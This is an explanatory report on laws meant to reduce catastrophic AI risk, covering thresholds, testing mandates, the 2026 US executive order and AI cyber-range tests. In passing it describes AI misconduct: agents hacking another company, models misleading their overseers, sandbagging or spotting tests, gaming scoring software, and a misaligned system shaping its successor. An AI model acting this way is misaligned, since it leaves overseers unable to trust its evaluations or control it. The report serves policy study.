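# Mandating versus prohibiting AI capabilities: which rules could reduce catastrophic AI risk

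## Catastrophic AI risk and the rules proposed against it

Governments can try to make artificial intelligence (AI) safer with two kinds of rule. A mandate requires a developer to do something, such as test a model or report an accident. A prohibition forbids anyone to build, release or use something. Legislators have proposed many of both. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that American state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025, of which almost 150 became law. The bills covered subjects as different as deepfakes, biased decision systems and rogue AI. Some were meant to reduce the chance that AI causes a catastrophe.

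Catastrophe here means mass death, destruction on a comparable scale, or a lasting loss of human control over AI. Some definitions are narrower. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economic model of AI regulation, counts only an irreversible loss of human control. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, counts only events in which more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die before it ends. Most of the proposed rules concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, because their proponents expect dangerous abilities to appear there first.

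### How a catastrophe could happen

In misuse, a person or group that wants to do great harm uses a model to make up for missing skill or staff. The usual example is an engineered virus. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that 73 percent of surveyed AI researchers had substantial or extreme concern about AI helping dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses.

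An AI-assisted pandemic attack depends on a series of steps, and blocking any one of them prevents the harm. The model must supply knowledge or reasoning that the attacker could not easily get elsewhere, the attacker must have access to the model, and it must answer requests its developer meant it to refuse. Someone must then obtain materials, carry out difficult laboratory work and release an agent that spreads. AI developers control only the early steps. Laboratories, public-health agencies and firms that sell synthetic DNA control much of the rest, so a government can act against an AI-assisted pandemic without regulating AI models.

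Cyberattack is the other main form of misuse. A model that finds unknown flaws in widely used software and writes the code to exploit them could let a small group attack power grids, hospitals and banks in many places at once. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) notes that models have already found and exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities. To reduce this risk, developers can restrict who uses a model or train it to refuse, and the owners of vital systems can isolate them from the internet. Defenders can also use the same model to find and repair flaws before attackers find them, so a rule that removes this skill from models takes it from defenders too. Curl and Rozenshtein describe this trade-off for restrictions on offensive capabilities generally.

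The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) in May and June 2026. They most often expected a major AI-driven harm event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Deliberate weaponization by humans ranked lower. The threshold for such an event was low, at 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, so the ranking may not apply to events that kill hundreds of millions.

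People could lose control of an AI system even if no user is malicious. Developers train a model to pursue goals, but it may end up with different goals from the ones they intended, which researchers call misalignment. Misalignment in an ordinary program is a nuisance, but the fear is that it could be catastrophic in a system that can plan over long periods, break into computers, copy itself and mislead the people watching it, once companies and governments have given such systems wide access and authority. The Los Angeles Times, in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), cites an early and much milder case, in which some 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company to solve a problem.

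Researchers worry most about AI doing AI research. A system could help build a far more capable successor before humans understand either one. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes this pathway as recursive self-improvement. A misaligned system could also shape its successor to serve its own goals.

To stop this sequence, developers could decline to build systems that capable, or learn to give them the intended goals. Failing that, they could deny the systems access to money, networks and research code, detect misbehavior early, or keep a shutdown method that works even on a system trying to evade it. Unlike misuse, this route depends on the premise that training will produce systems whose aims differ from their developers' and stay different despite efforts to correct them. Another difference is that a model can escape control inside the company that trained it, before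 any customer has seen it, so a rule that takes effect only at release may come too late.

### How likely it is

Gan's paper quotes estimates of 75 percent, 25 percent, and 5 to 10 percent side by side. The people who gave them were estimating different things, so the figures don't necessarily conflict.

The 75 percent comes from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from the AI Futures Project dated August 5, 2026. It is the chance of an irreversible AI takeover during a "takeoff", the period from the full automation of software engineering to AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The project supposes that developers going at full speed complete the takeoff in a year and a half. Spread evenly, the risk is roughly 7 percent for each month that begins without a takeover having happened. The project offers the 75 percent "for the sake of example",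 as something that imagined risk assessors might conclude, and calls itself highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. Because the number is an example and assumes that the takeoff happens, it is not a forecast that AI will probably take over.

Samotsvety (2022), a group of forecasters with strong track records, published the 25 percent estimate on September 9, 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. It is the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100, provided that no other catastrophe comes before AI of the relevant kind. Eleven members answered, and the group dropped the highest and lowest answers and took the geometric mean of the odds on the rest. Individual answers ranged from 3 to 91.5 percent. The five members who had not been highly engaged in effective altruism, a movement much concerned with AI risk, had a combined estimate of 14 percent.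 When the same eleven people were asked about any existential catastrophe from AI, on the condition that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070, their estimate was 38 percent, 13 points higher.

The medians of 5 to 10 percent match the results of a survey from October 2023, which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports. The researchers who ran it wrote to people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 15 percent of them took part. Each respondent to the extinction questions saw one of three wordings:

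- Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment: median 5 percent, mean 16.2.
- Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome: median 10 percent, mean 19.4.
- Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years: median 5 percent, mean 14.4.

Extinction through loss of control is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it cannot be more probable than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet the group that saw the narrower question had the higher median answer. The survey's report warns of such framing effects and cites an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by almost six orders of magnitude, depending on how the experimenters asked.

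The median for the first wording rose to 10 percent in a later round of the same survey series, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account of AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. AI Impacts, the research group behind the series, collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Researchers at the frontier companies are probably underrepresented in the sample, because those companies now publish less. Some of them give comparable numbers in public. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10 percent, the Los Angeles Times reported.

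The estimated probability of mass deaths from AI is somewhat lower than that of disempowerment, and it depends heavily on how fast AI advances. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 2 percent chance that an AI-related catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10 percent if it is rapid. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports the widest gap, from a project that brought together 22 people who disagreed. The concerned participants, all experts in the field, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, while the skeptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent.

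None of these people had past cases to count, and no experiment could settle their disagreement. The surveys show that serious concern is common among AI researchers and predates the alarms of 2026, but their estimates are too imprecise to write into a statute. A legislature that wants to cap the probability of catastrophe directly has to find assessors who can estimate it much better. It can avoid the estimate by regulating something easier to observe, such as computing power or a test score, but then it has to trust that the substitute tracks the danger.

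### How developers make and use a frontier model

A developer builds a model by running enormous amounts of text and other data through a neural network on thousands of specialized chips and adjusting the network's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the data well. Further training teaches it to follow instructions, use tools and refuse certain requests. The finished weights are stored in a computer file, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. During training, a government can limit how much computation a developer uses, ban a kind of model, or require the developer to protect the weights from theft.

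Internal use comes next and may last for months before the public sees anything. In Gan's account, a laboratory divides its computing power among serving customers, research to make models more capable, and research to make them safer. All three compete for the same chips. Because models now help with research, the newest one can speed up the development of its successor before being released. Outsiders see little of this stage unless the law gives them access.

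Most companies then release a model as a service. Users send requests over the internet and receive answers, while the weights stay on computers that the developer controls. The developer can watch for dangerous requests, refuse them, close accounts, and correct or withdraw the model. A government can also order a withdrawal. On June 12, 2026, the US government directed that foreign nationals lose access to two Anthropic models already on the market, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

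Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can then download the model, run it privately and retrain it, including to remove its refusals. No later order can recall the copies, so a rule on the developer can prevent misuse of such a model only if it applies before publication.

Rules can also apply to other parties. Curl and Rozenshtein trace a chain from chip designers and manufacturers, through cloud companies, data suppliers and model developers, to the businesses that deploy applications, the platforms around them and end users. They find that interventions are less targeted the earlier in the chain they apply. A limit on chips affects medical research as well as weapons research, while a rule for end users can target only the harmful act but has to reach millions of people.

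### Compute thresholds and capability thresholds

Legislators rarely want to burden every small firm and university that trains a model, so they need to specify which models a rule covers.

A compute threshold uses the amount of computation that went into training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps on decimal numbers. For a language model, engineers commonly estimate the total as

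training FLOP ≈ 6 × weights × tokens,

where tokens are the word fragments in the training data and the weights are those the model uses at each step. A model with one trillion weights, trained on ten trillion tokens, would take about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Several state laws define frontier models by a figure of this sort.

A threshold based on training computation is practical because a developer knows the approximate number before training starts, and an inspector can compare it with the chips and electricity on site. But the danger depends on what a model can do, and computation is an imperfect measure of that. Better methods yield the same ability from less computation, and a company can train a small model on the answers of a large one. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated quickly. Gan cites an estimate that training computation has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. If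 that continues, a threshold set at today's largest training run will be a sixteenth of the largest run in two years.

A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, such as give a novice real help with a biological weapon or carry out AI research unaided. The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes thresholds for automated AI research that would give companies that cross them incentives to shift resources toward safer work. The AI Futures Project suggests a cap on a general index of ability for the models that companies use in research. Such thresholds are more directly tied to the harm, but someone has to measure the ability, which is possible only once a model at least partly exists. The developer may prefer a low result, and the AI Futures Project warns that companies could make their models underperform on the relevant tests, though it thinks auditors could probably detect this.

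Setting a threshold for a complete halt means deciding where development should stop. A forum post, *AI breakout time a mechanism for an enforceable AI pause*, lists options including freezing each company at its present level, letting the others catch up with the leader, and capping the number of chips anyone may hold. Compute and risk thresholds can also be used in sequence, with the simpler compute check determining which models are audited for risk. *New AI safety treaty paper out* summarizes a treaty under which developers who cross a compute threshold would be audited, and public safety institutes could then pause development if they judged the risks unacceptable.

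### The families of rule

Lawmakers choosing among these rules face what GovAI calls an evidence dilemma. Acting early can entrench policies that do not work, while waiting can leave society exposed. The main proposals fall into eight families. Superintelligence, in the fifth row, means AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual work.

| Family | What the rule does | Where it applies |
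|---|---|---|
| Testing | Requires developers to measure dangerous capabilities | Training, internal use, before release |
| Disclosure and audit | Requires safety plans, incident reports and outside inspection | All stages |
| Approval | Requires government permission before release | Before release |
| Bans on capabilities and uses | Forbids particular abilities or applications | Training, release and use |
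| Bans on superintelligence | Forbids building it, or halts frontier development | Training |
| Pace limits | Slows the advance of frontier capability | Training and internal use |
| Research funding | Requires money or computing power for safety research | Alongside development |
| Shutdown, security and supply controls | Requires off-switches and protected weights; restricts chips and dangerous materials | All stages, and outside the model |

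## What a rule needs safety science to supply

A drafter can often write the same rule as a mandate or as a prohibition. "No release without safeguard X" prohibits releasing a model that lacks X, which is logically equivalent to requiring developers to install X before release. The wording can also hide how severe a rule is. Requiring a safeguard that nobody has invented amounts to banning release, while a ban on superintelligence that lapses once a developer proves its system safe amounts to an approval requirement that is very hard to meet.

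*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) divides rules differently, into substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI systems, and process regulation, which limits how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a required nutrition label is a process rule. The paper argues that ignorance about AI risk can be a fair reason to postpone a substantive rule but is a reason to pass a process rule, because process rules add to what is known about the risk.

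### Burden of proof and default outcomes

Rules differ in practice in who must prove what, and in their default outcome, which is what the law allows when the proof is missing, late or inconclusive. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment by an international group of experts, describes two ways to assign the burden of proof. Some schemes trigger protective measures when new evidence of risk appears, while others require developers to provide evidence of safety before they release a model. If nobody can measure the danger, officials have no grounds to act under the first kind of scheme, and developers have no grounds to release under the second.

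The extreme version of the developer's burden is the "hard" precautionary principle, which prohibits any activity that might endanger the public until its promoter proves it harmless. Winter and Bullock (2026) reject this principle in *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance. They expect it would block transformative AI for the foreseeable future, because every revolutionary technology carries some risk. They also object that it ignores harm the regulation itself might do.

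A small calculation shows what is at stake in the choice of default. Suppose that releasing a model causes a catastrophe of size H with probability p, and that waiting costs society a benefit of size B. Waiting is better when

p × H > B.

If the catastrophe is a thousand times as bad as the delay, waiting is better whenever p exceeds 0.1 percent. But estimating p requires the evidence that is missing. Winter and Bullock also dispute the other two terms. Powerful AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war, which would make B enormous too, and a delay in democracies may not remove the danger if authoritarian states continue the research. Choosing a default outcome therefore means choosing which error to risk, and a legislature makes that choice even if the statute doesn't specify a default.

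OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, published on June 2, 2026, would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, to evaluate the most capable models before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release. Much could depend on the deadline clause, which would let a developer release its model without penalty if CAISI missed the statutory deadline, for instance because it lacked staff or hardware. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a provision-by-provision commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that such a rule constrains developers least when the agency is most overloaded. The remaining checks are publicity before release and legal liability afterward, which cannot undo a catastrophe.

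Khan suggests a different default for a missed deadline, such as a limited extension. That would fix a delay caused by a shortage of staff. It would help less if the evaluator had no reliable method, because another month is unlikely to produce one. A veto wouldn't supply a method either. Anthropic's framework would let the government block or reverse deployments that fail its tests, but someone would still have to decide what counts as failing.

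### Five questions for grading a rule

Each rule leans on safety science at different points. Five questions locate them:

1. Can anyone measure the trigger, meaning the fact that brings the rule into play?
2. Does the threshold track the harm?
3. Does a safeguard exist that works?
4. Can an outsider check compliance?
5. Does anyone know what should relax or tighten the rule later?

These questions and the grades below are original to this comparison and come from no published source.

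Some triggers, such as training computation, are easy to measure, but dangerous abilities are much harder. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), performance on tests before release does not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the world, and it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, as saying that it is hard to draw conclusions beyond the specific settings of a test. Khan finds no agreed measure of recursive self-improvement. A trigger can also fail because it lacks a legal definition. Khan notes that four years after a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, the United States still had no settled definition of a reportable incident.

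A measurable threshold may have little to do with danger. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock note that the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model behind R1, a state-of-the-art reasoning system released in January 2025. That figure excludes earlier experiments, so the full cost was higher, but the gap is still wide. Winter and Bullock would let an agency define which models a law covers, because an agency can update a definition faster than a legislature can. Casper and colleagues defend crude thresholds for light duties. If a registration rule covers a harmless model, the company does some unnecessary paperwork, whereas the same mistake under a ban could destroy a useful product.

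Some rules also need a remedy that works. The 2026 edition of the safety report finds that safeguards are improving, but that users can sometimes still get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. Developers can layer several defenses so that an attacker has to beat all of them. Much of that protection disappears when a developer publishes the weights.

Checking compliance takes people as well as methods. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), Newsom signed two laws in September 2026, one setting standards for "independent verification organizations" and one creating a registry of AI evaluators. He also asked experts to advise by November on whether the state should set standards for an adequate audit. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind both laws, has pointed to a conflict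 of interest, because evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate. Khan doubts that there are many qualified auditors yet. She suggests that, with only about five frontier developers to examine, government staff might do the job sooner and more independently than a new private industry.

Winter and Bullock favor "if-then" rules, which tighten restrictions only when a condition specified in advance occurs. A halt also needs a condition for restarting, which is difficult to write while nobody knows how much a given amount of safety research lowers the danger of later models.

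The answers yield three grades of dependence on safety science:

- **Low:** officials can run the rule using counts, records and ordinary inspection.
- **Medium:** the rule relies on a measurement or safeguard that works only partly, but it still does some good when that part fails.
- **High:** the rule achieves its purpose only if someone supplies an answer that nobody can now give reliably.

A rule may need one grade for starting it and another for ending it. Officials could enforce a cap on training computation with electricity records and chip counts, yet have no scientific basis for deciding when to lift it. A low grade also doesn't mean that a rule is good, since a law against owning computers would get one. Curl and Rozenshtein compare AI policies by seven design factors, including the effect on concentration of power and the feasibility of enforcement, and a rule that needs little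 science can still do badly on those.

### Example: a model that may help a novice make a pathogen

In 2025, several companies could not rule out that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They added safeguards and released the models.

Regulators want to measure what is usually called uplift, the novice's chance of success with the model minus the chance with other resources alone. Most tests measure something easier. The Virology Capabilities Test, for instance, consists of multiple-choice questions with several correct options. A model may answer them well and still be of little use to a beginner who doesn't know what to ask or lacks the manual skill to follow the answer.

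One remedy is to test people as they use a model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a study done on computers. Ten participants without scientific training worked through written and multiple-choice tasks over two months, and 47 with scientific backgrounds and programming experience did longer coding tasks, typically one each. This design tests how novices use a model, but not laboratory skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomized trial in a physical laboratory, which its researchers call the largest public one on novices in this kind of biology. Earlier hands-on studies were rare and tended to be short or to have ten participants or fewer.

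Small trials cannot rule out a substantial success rate. If ten novices try a procedure with a model's help and all fail, the true success rate could still be 26 percent, because ten failures in a row would happen about one time in twenty at that rate (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Ruling out rates above 1 percent by the same standard would require about 300 novices to try and all fail. An evaluator with a few weeks before a release also cannot wait for a trial like the laboratory one, which tested models from mid-2025 and whose report appeared in February 2026.

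Three rules could apply to the model. A testing duty would require developers above a compute threshold to test for uplift and report the result before release. An approval rule would forbid release until an authority accepted evidence that the model, with its safeguards, gives novices no material help. A ban would make it an offense to build or release a model capable of giving that help.

| | Testing duty | Approval rule | Ban |
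|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training computation, which the developer can count | The same count | Missing: a reliable measure of the ability |
| Link between threshold and harm | Loose, but tolerable for a reporting duty | Missing: an agreed limit on acceptable uplift | Missing: the same limit, which here decides guilt |
| Safeguard | Not part of the rule | Missing: proof that refusals and access controls hold | Missing: proof that the ability is gone |
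| Check on compliance | Easy to confirm that a test took place; hard to confirm that it was thorough | Needs assessors who can judge the evidence | Needs inspectors who can find a hidden ability |
| Later changes | Missing: the result that should lead to action | Missing: evidence that would justify changing the limit | Missing: the fact that would justify repeal |
| Default when results are inconclusive | Release, with a report | No release | Depends on who must prove the ability |
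| Dependence on safety science | Medium | High | High |

The testing duty rates medium because a flawed test can still reveal an alarming ability, and officials or makers of synthetic DNA could then take precautions. But the duty can also give false reassurance, since a developer can technically comply while making little effort to draw out the model's best performance, then report that it found nothing.

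Under the approval rule, the developer would have to present a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Results like those of 2025 would not be enough for release unless the developer could show that its safeguards made up for the doubt, which would be far harder with open weights. Gaps in the science would therefore delay release, and the public would lose whatever the model would have done for medicine. Impatient officials might also start to accept weak arguments.

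The ban might stop nothing, even though it sounds like the strictest rule. If a prosecutor has to prove that the model gives material help, a test that merely fails to rule out such help does not prove the offense, and the release is lawful. If the developer has to prove that the ability is absent, the ban is in effect an approval rule. The ban is also harder to obey at the training stage, because a developer would have to predict the ability before there is a model to test. The legislature could avoid these problems by banning something measurable, such as all training above a certain amount of computation. That rule would depend much less on biological testing, but it would also stop models that pose no biological danger.

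### Acting on thin evidence

Since so many of these answers are missing, lawmakers must decide how much to do without them. *Trust but Verify*, from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, describes how a law can ease the evidence dilemma by generating evidence itself. California's SB 53, the narrower law that followed SB 1047, requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report certain safety incidents (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*). The Carnegie Endowment calls this approach "trust but verify", and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) first set it out. Companies design their own precautions, because they hold much of the technical knowledge, and disclose the evidence behind them. Public bodies then check the companies' claims.

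The part of the rule that relies on trust can start at once, but verification is harder because auditors and methods are in short supply. A company that writes its own safety plan also sets the standard others use to judge it. Khan makes this criticism of the annual audits in OpenAI's proposal, which would check whether a developer followed its own framework but not whether its published reports were complete.

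A stricter approach is to require evidence of harm before passing any burdensome rule. Newsom took roughly this position when he vetoed SB 1047, writing that the state's approach must rest on empirical evidence and science. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, has argued that governments should leave existing rules alone until they understand what risk AI adds to that of earlier computer systems. This position is attractive because mistaken rules also harm people. Winter and Bullock, for example, think heavy regulation of nuclear power held back clean energy and so caused deaths from air pollution.

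Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is a biased sample. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problems but never published a report on them. Researchers also find it easier to study harms that show up in a laboratory than harms that arise in society. A long record without accidents can mislead too, as the shuttle Challenger's nine successful launches did before it exploded on the tenth. A high standard of proof favors inaction most strongly where the danger is new. Casper and colleagues also quote a doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without reasonably positive evidence.

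The tobacco comparison shows that an industry can abuse a demand for proof, but not that any particular AI danger is real. The argument is stronger for process rules, which cost little and reduce the ignorance that critics complain of. Casper and colleagues list fifteen, including registration of frontier models, third-party risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine and the United States one. They answer the objection that the information might lead to heavier regulation later by saying that it would do so only by persuading policymakers. None of this justifies a ban based on thin evidence, and they concede that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone one. The case for an early ban has to rest chiefly on the claim that the harm would be irreversible and might come without warning.

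Winter and Bullock propose "radical optionality", a strategy in which governments avoid heavy regulation for now while they build the capacity to regulate well. It rests on four assumptions: that AI as transformative as the industrial revolution could arrive within ten years, that its risks and benefits are deeply uncertain, that a technology with AI's military uses will eventually need some public oversight, and that the institutions for that oversight take years to build. The essay recommends reporting duties, whistleblower protection, government testing, better security for model weights and much more hiring of experts. The strategy is radical in its budget. Given the stakes, Winter and Bullock would accept a 95 percent chance that the money for a measure is wasted, provided the measure does little to slow innovation.

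They call for legislative oversight to address the worry that well-equipped regulators will look for things to regulate, and they leave expanded emergency powers off their list because a government could abuse them. Timing is a more serious difficulty, because keeping options open is valuable only if evidence arrives while the options still exist. A developer cannot withdraw published weights, and a system that escapes control inside a company may leave regulators no time to respond. An if-then rule passed in advance would help in both cases, but only if somebody can detect when its condition is met, and the measurements needed to do that for novice uplift or automated AI research are now missing.

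There is considerable agreement on gathering information early, but less on what to do before it arrives. Both camps cite the history of the ozone layer. Winter and Bullock describe the treaty that phased out ozone-destroying chemicals as a successful government intervention. Casper and colleagues quote historians who say that scientists predicted the damage first, and that the prediction led people to look for it.

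### The order in which the pieces must come

Even a legislature that wants strong rules has to put them in place in a workable order. Khan's main criticism of OpenAI's blueprint is that its list of duties is a sequence with "unstated prerequisites". Audits need auditors, and certifying auditors requires common standards. Testing before release requires a method and a definition of "severe risk". The blueprint never defines that term, although its rules for evaluation, whistleblowing and liability all depend on it. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop the measures of recursive self-improvement later, in collaboration with the developers whose systems will be measured. Khan accepts that the companies have expertise the government lacks, but wants published methods, independent validation and final authorship by the public body.

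Some parts of OpenAI's blueprint could start almost immediately. Developers already publish safety frameworks that Congress could use as templates for disclosure, and American law has long protected whistleblowers. Other parts would take years. The blueprint would also preempt, or displace, state laws on frontier safety, which Congress could do in a single vote, long before CAISI had working tests. SB 53 is already in force, with its own definitions and penalties. The danger is that early preemption would remove its overlapping duties before the federal system could replace them.

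## Mandatory testing for dangerous capabilities

A testing mandate requires someone to measure what a frontier model can do before outsiders get access. The measurement reduces risk only if somebody acts on the result. A developer might add safeguards or postpone a release, or the owners of vulnerable computer systems might repair them before an attacker has the same model. So the rule needs a test accurate enough to act on and somebody with a reason to act.

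### How an evaluation works

A dangerous-capability evaluation starts from a threat model, which describes who might cause the harm, by what steps, and which of those steps AI would make easier. In one threat model for cyberattack, a small criminal group with ordinary skills uses an AI model to take over a company's network. Evaluators use the threat model to identify which abilities matter. An ability to move from one computer to the next without human guidance would help this group much more than skill at solving equations.

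Evaluators can't let a model attack a real company, so they design tasks that stand in for the attack. The cheapest are written questions about computer security. Short exercises, such as finding a flaw in one program, are more realistic. A cyber range, which is a simulated network with planted flaws, is more realistic still. The counterpart in biology is a laboratory trial with human novices. More realistic tests are more expensive and take longer, so an evaluator might ask thousands of written questions but run only ten attempts on a range.

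The next step is elicitation, in which evaluators try to bring out the model's best performance, because attackers will try to do the same. They usually want a version of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests, since a refusal can hide an ability that a determined user might unlock later. They also give the model tools for running commands and keeping notes, plenty of computation, and several attempts at each task. A small number of attempts can still miss an ability. If a model succeeds at a task 5 percent of the time, an evaluator who tries five times has about a 77 percent chance of seeing no success (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77), while an attacker who tries 50 times has about a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

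Scoring turns the record of what the model did into a number. This is simple if the task was to steal a planted file. It is harder if the model completed most of the task, or if it found a way to make the scoring software report success without doing the task.

The evaluator then compares the score with a threshold. Ideally, the threshold comes from the threat model and marks the point at which the model would substantially help the criminal group. A careful evaluator sets a warning level somewhat below that point, because users may find better ways to run the model after release. The last step is to decide whether to release the model, restrict it, add safeguards, test further or hold it back. A law can leave this decision to the developer. If it instead lets an agency block the release, the testing duty becomes an approval rule.

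A statute that says only "test for dangerous cyber capabilities" leaves the developer to choose the tasks, the effort and the threshold.

### Voluntary access under the June 2026 executive order

The United States has a voluntary testing scheme, which President Donald Trump created on June 2, 2026, through Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order directs several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners. The aim is to let operators of critical infrastructure strengthen their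 defenses early.

Under the order, the 30 days come before release to the partners, though press accounts often describe them as a period before public release, which may happen later. The order also states that nothing in this scheme authorizes a mandatory license or permit for new models. According to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, an earlier draft would have asked for up to 90 days, and industry representatives argued that this would slow their products.

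In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, lists ways the scheme could miss a dangerous model. A major developer may decline to take part, the criteria for covered models may be too narrow, or the review may be too short to find the risk. The order provides no new money and doesn't specify what resources the technical work will get. The Service also notes that storing sensitive details about models together in federal systems could attract attackers.

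When the order appeared, Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, argued against relying on companies' goodwill. In the *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), he accepted that responsible companies had worked with the government after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, but said that nobody could trust that this would always be the norm. His critics can point to OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive", as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. But one company's cooperation is little evidence that the developers who most need testing would also take part.

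Outsiders cannot judge how well the scheme works. The administration finished the detailed framework by the start of August 2026 and kept it confidential. In September, CBS News found that neither the government nor the companies had to publish results, or even disclose who had taken part. The Semafor column *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* defends some of this secrecy. It argues that the scheme's practical use is to give the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, which it might reasonably want to keep private, and that nobody expects a test to certify a model as safe. Test questions also have good reason to be secret, because a developer could train a model on them. Neither reason explains why the public shouldn't know which models have been reviewed.

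Mingyan Liu objects to the NSA director's dual role in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The director controls both the standard and the decision on whether a model meets it, so no outside expert can catch mistakes. Liu would add assessors from federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities, work for defense agencies, and don't depend on AI developers for money. The government would keep the final decision. The extra assessment would add time to a short review, but Liu thinks the delay would be manageable because the contracts and staff already exist.

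### The American AI Security Act

Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a mandatory version on November 10, 2026. Their American AI Security Act would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before first releasing them, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. Developers would also have to provide information about training, safety tests and deployment plans, according to MeriTalk, a news outlet that covers government technology. The Commerce Department would write the regulations with defense and intelligence agencies. The bill is before two House committees and will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

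The reviews would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. They would last 30 days, with a single 30-day extension, as New Jersey 101.5 reported in *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model, but could deploy it if the government failed to finish the review on time.

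OpenAI's proposal contains a similar clause, and Khan's objection about an overloaded agency applies here too. Suppose that five developers each submitted six models or major updates a year. If each review took 30 days, the NSA would have two or three open at any moment on average, and more when competitors released models in the same month. If the agency could not keep up, the review would amount to a waiting period of at most 60 days. Congress could reduce the problem by starting the clock only once the NSA confirmed that it had full access and all the documents, so that developers could not gain by handing over material slowly.

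According to MeriTalk, Gottheimer argues that outside testing organizations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. Clearances matter for some threats because an evaluator testing whether a model would help someone build a weapon needs to know which secret facts are decisive, and a private firm may not be allowed to know them. The research centers that Liu proposes would partly address this objection, since they already do secret work.

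The order and the bill share two gaps. The order covers only cyber abilities. The reviews that MeriTalk describes would add weapons, but not the abilities most relevant to loss of control, such as carrying out AI research unaided or evading supervision. Neither the order nor the bill clearly covers a developer's internal use of a model before release. The bill would cover that use only if the regulations defined "deployment" to include it.

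### What tests have found

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a cyber range that resembles a company's network. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, starting with looking around it. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a limit of 10 million tokens per attempt, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, the oldest model, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, the newest. In April 2026, AISI reported that a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, took over the entire network in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

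The comparison between models is the most reliable part of this result, because they all faced the same network. The implications for real companies are less clear, because nobody was defending the simulated network and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore did not conclude that Mythos Preview could take over a well-defended system. Still, a regulator with no other information would have learned that in under two years models had gone from failing almost at once to sometimes finishing, which is enough to justify warning hospitals and electricity companies.

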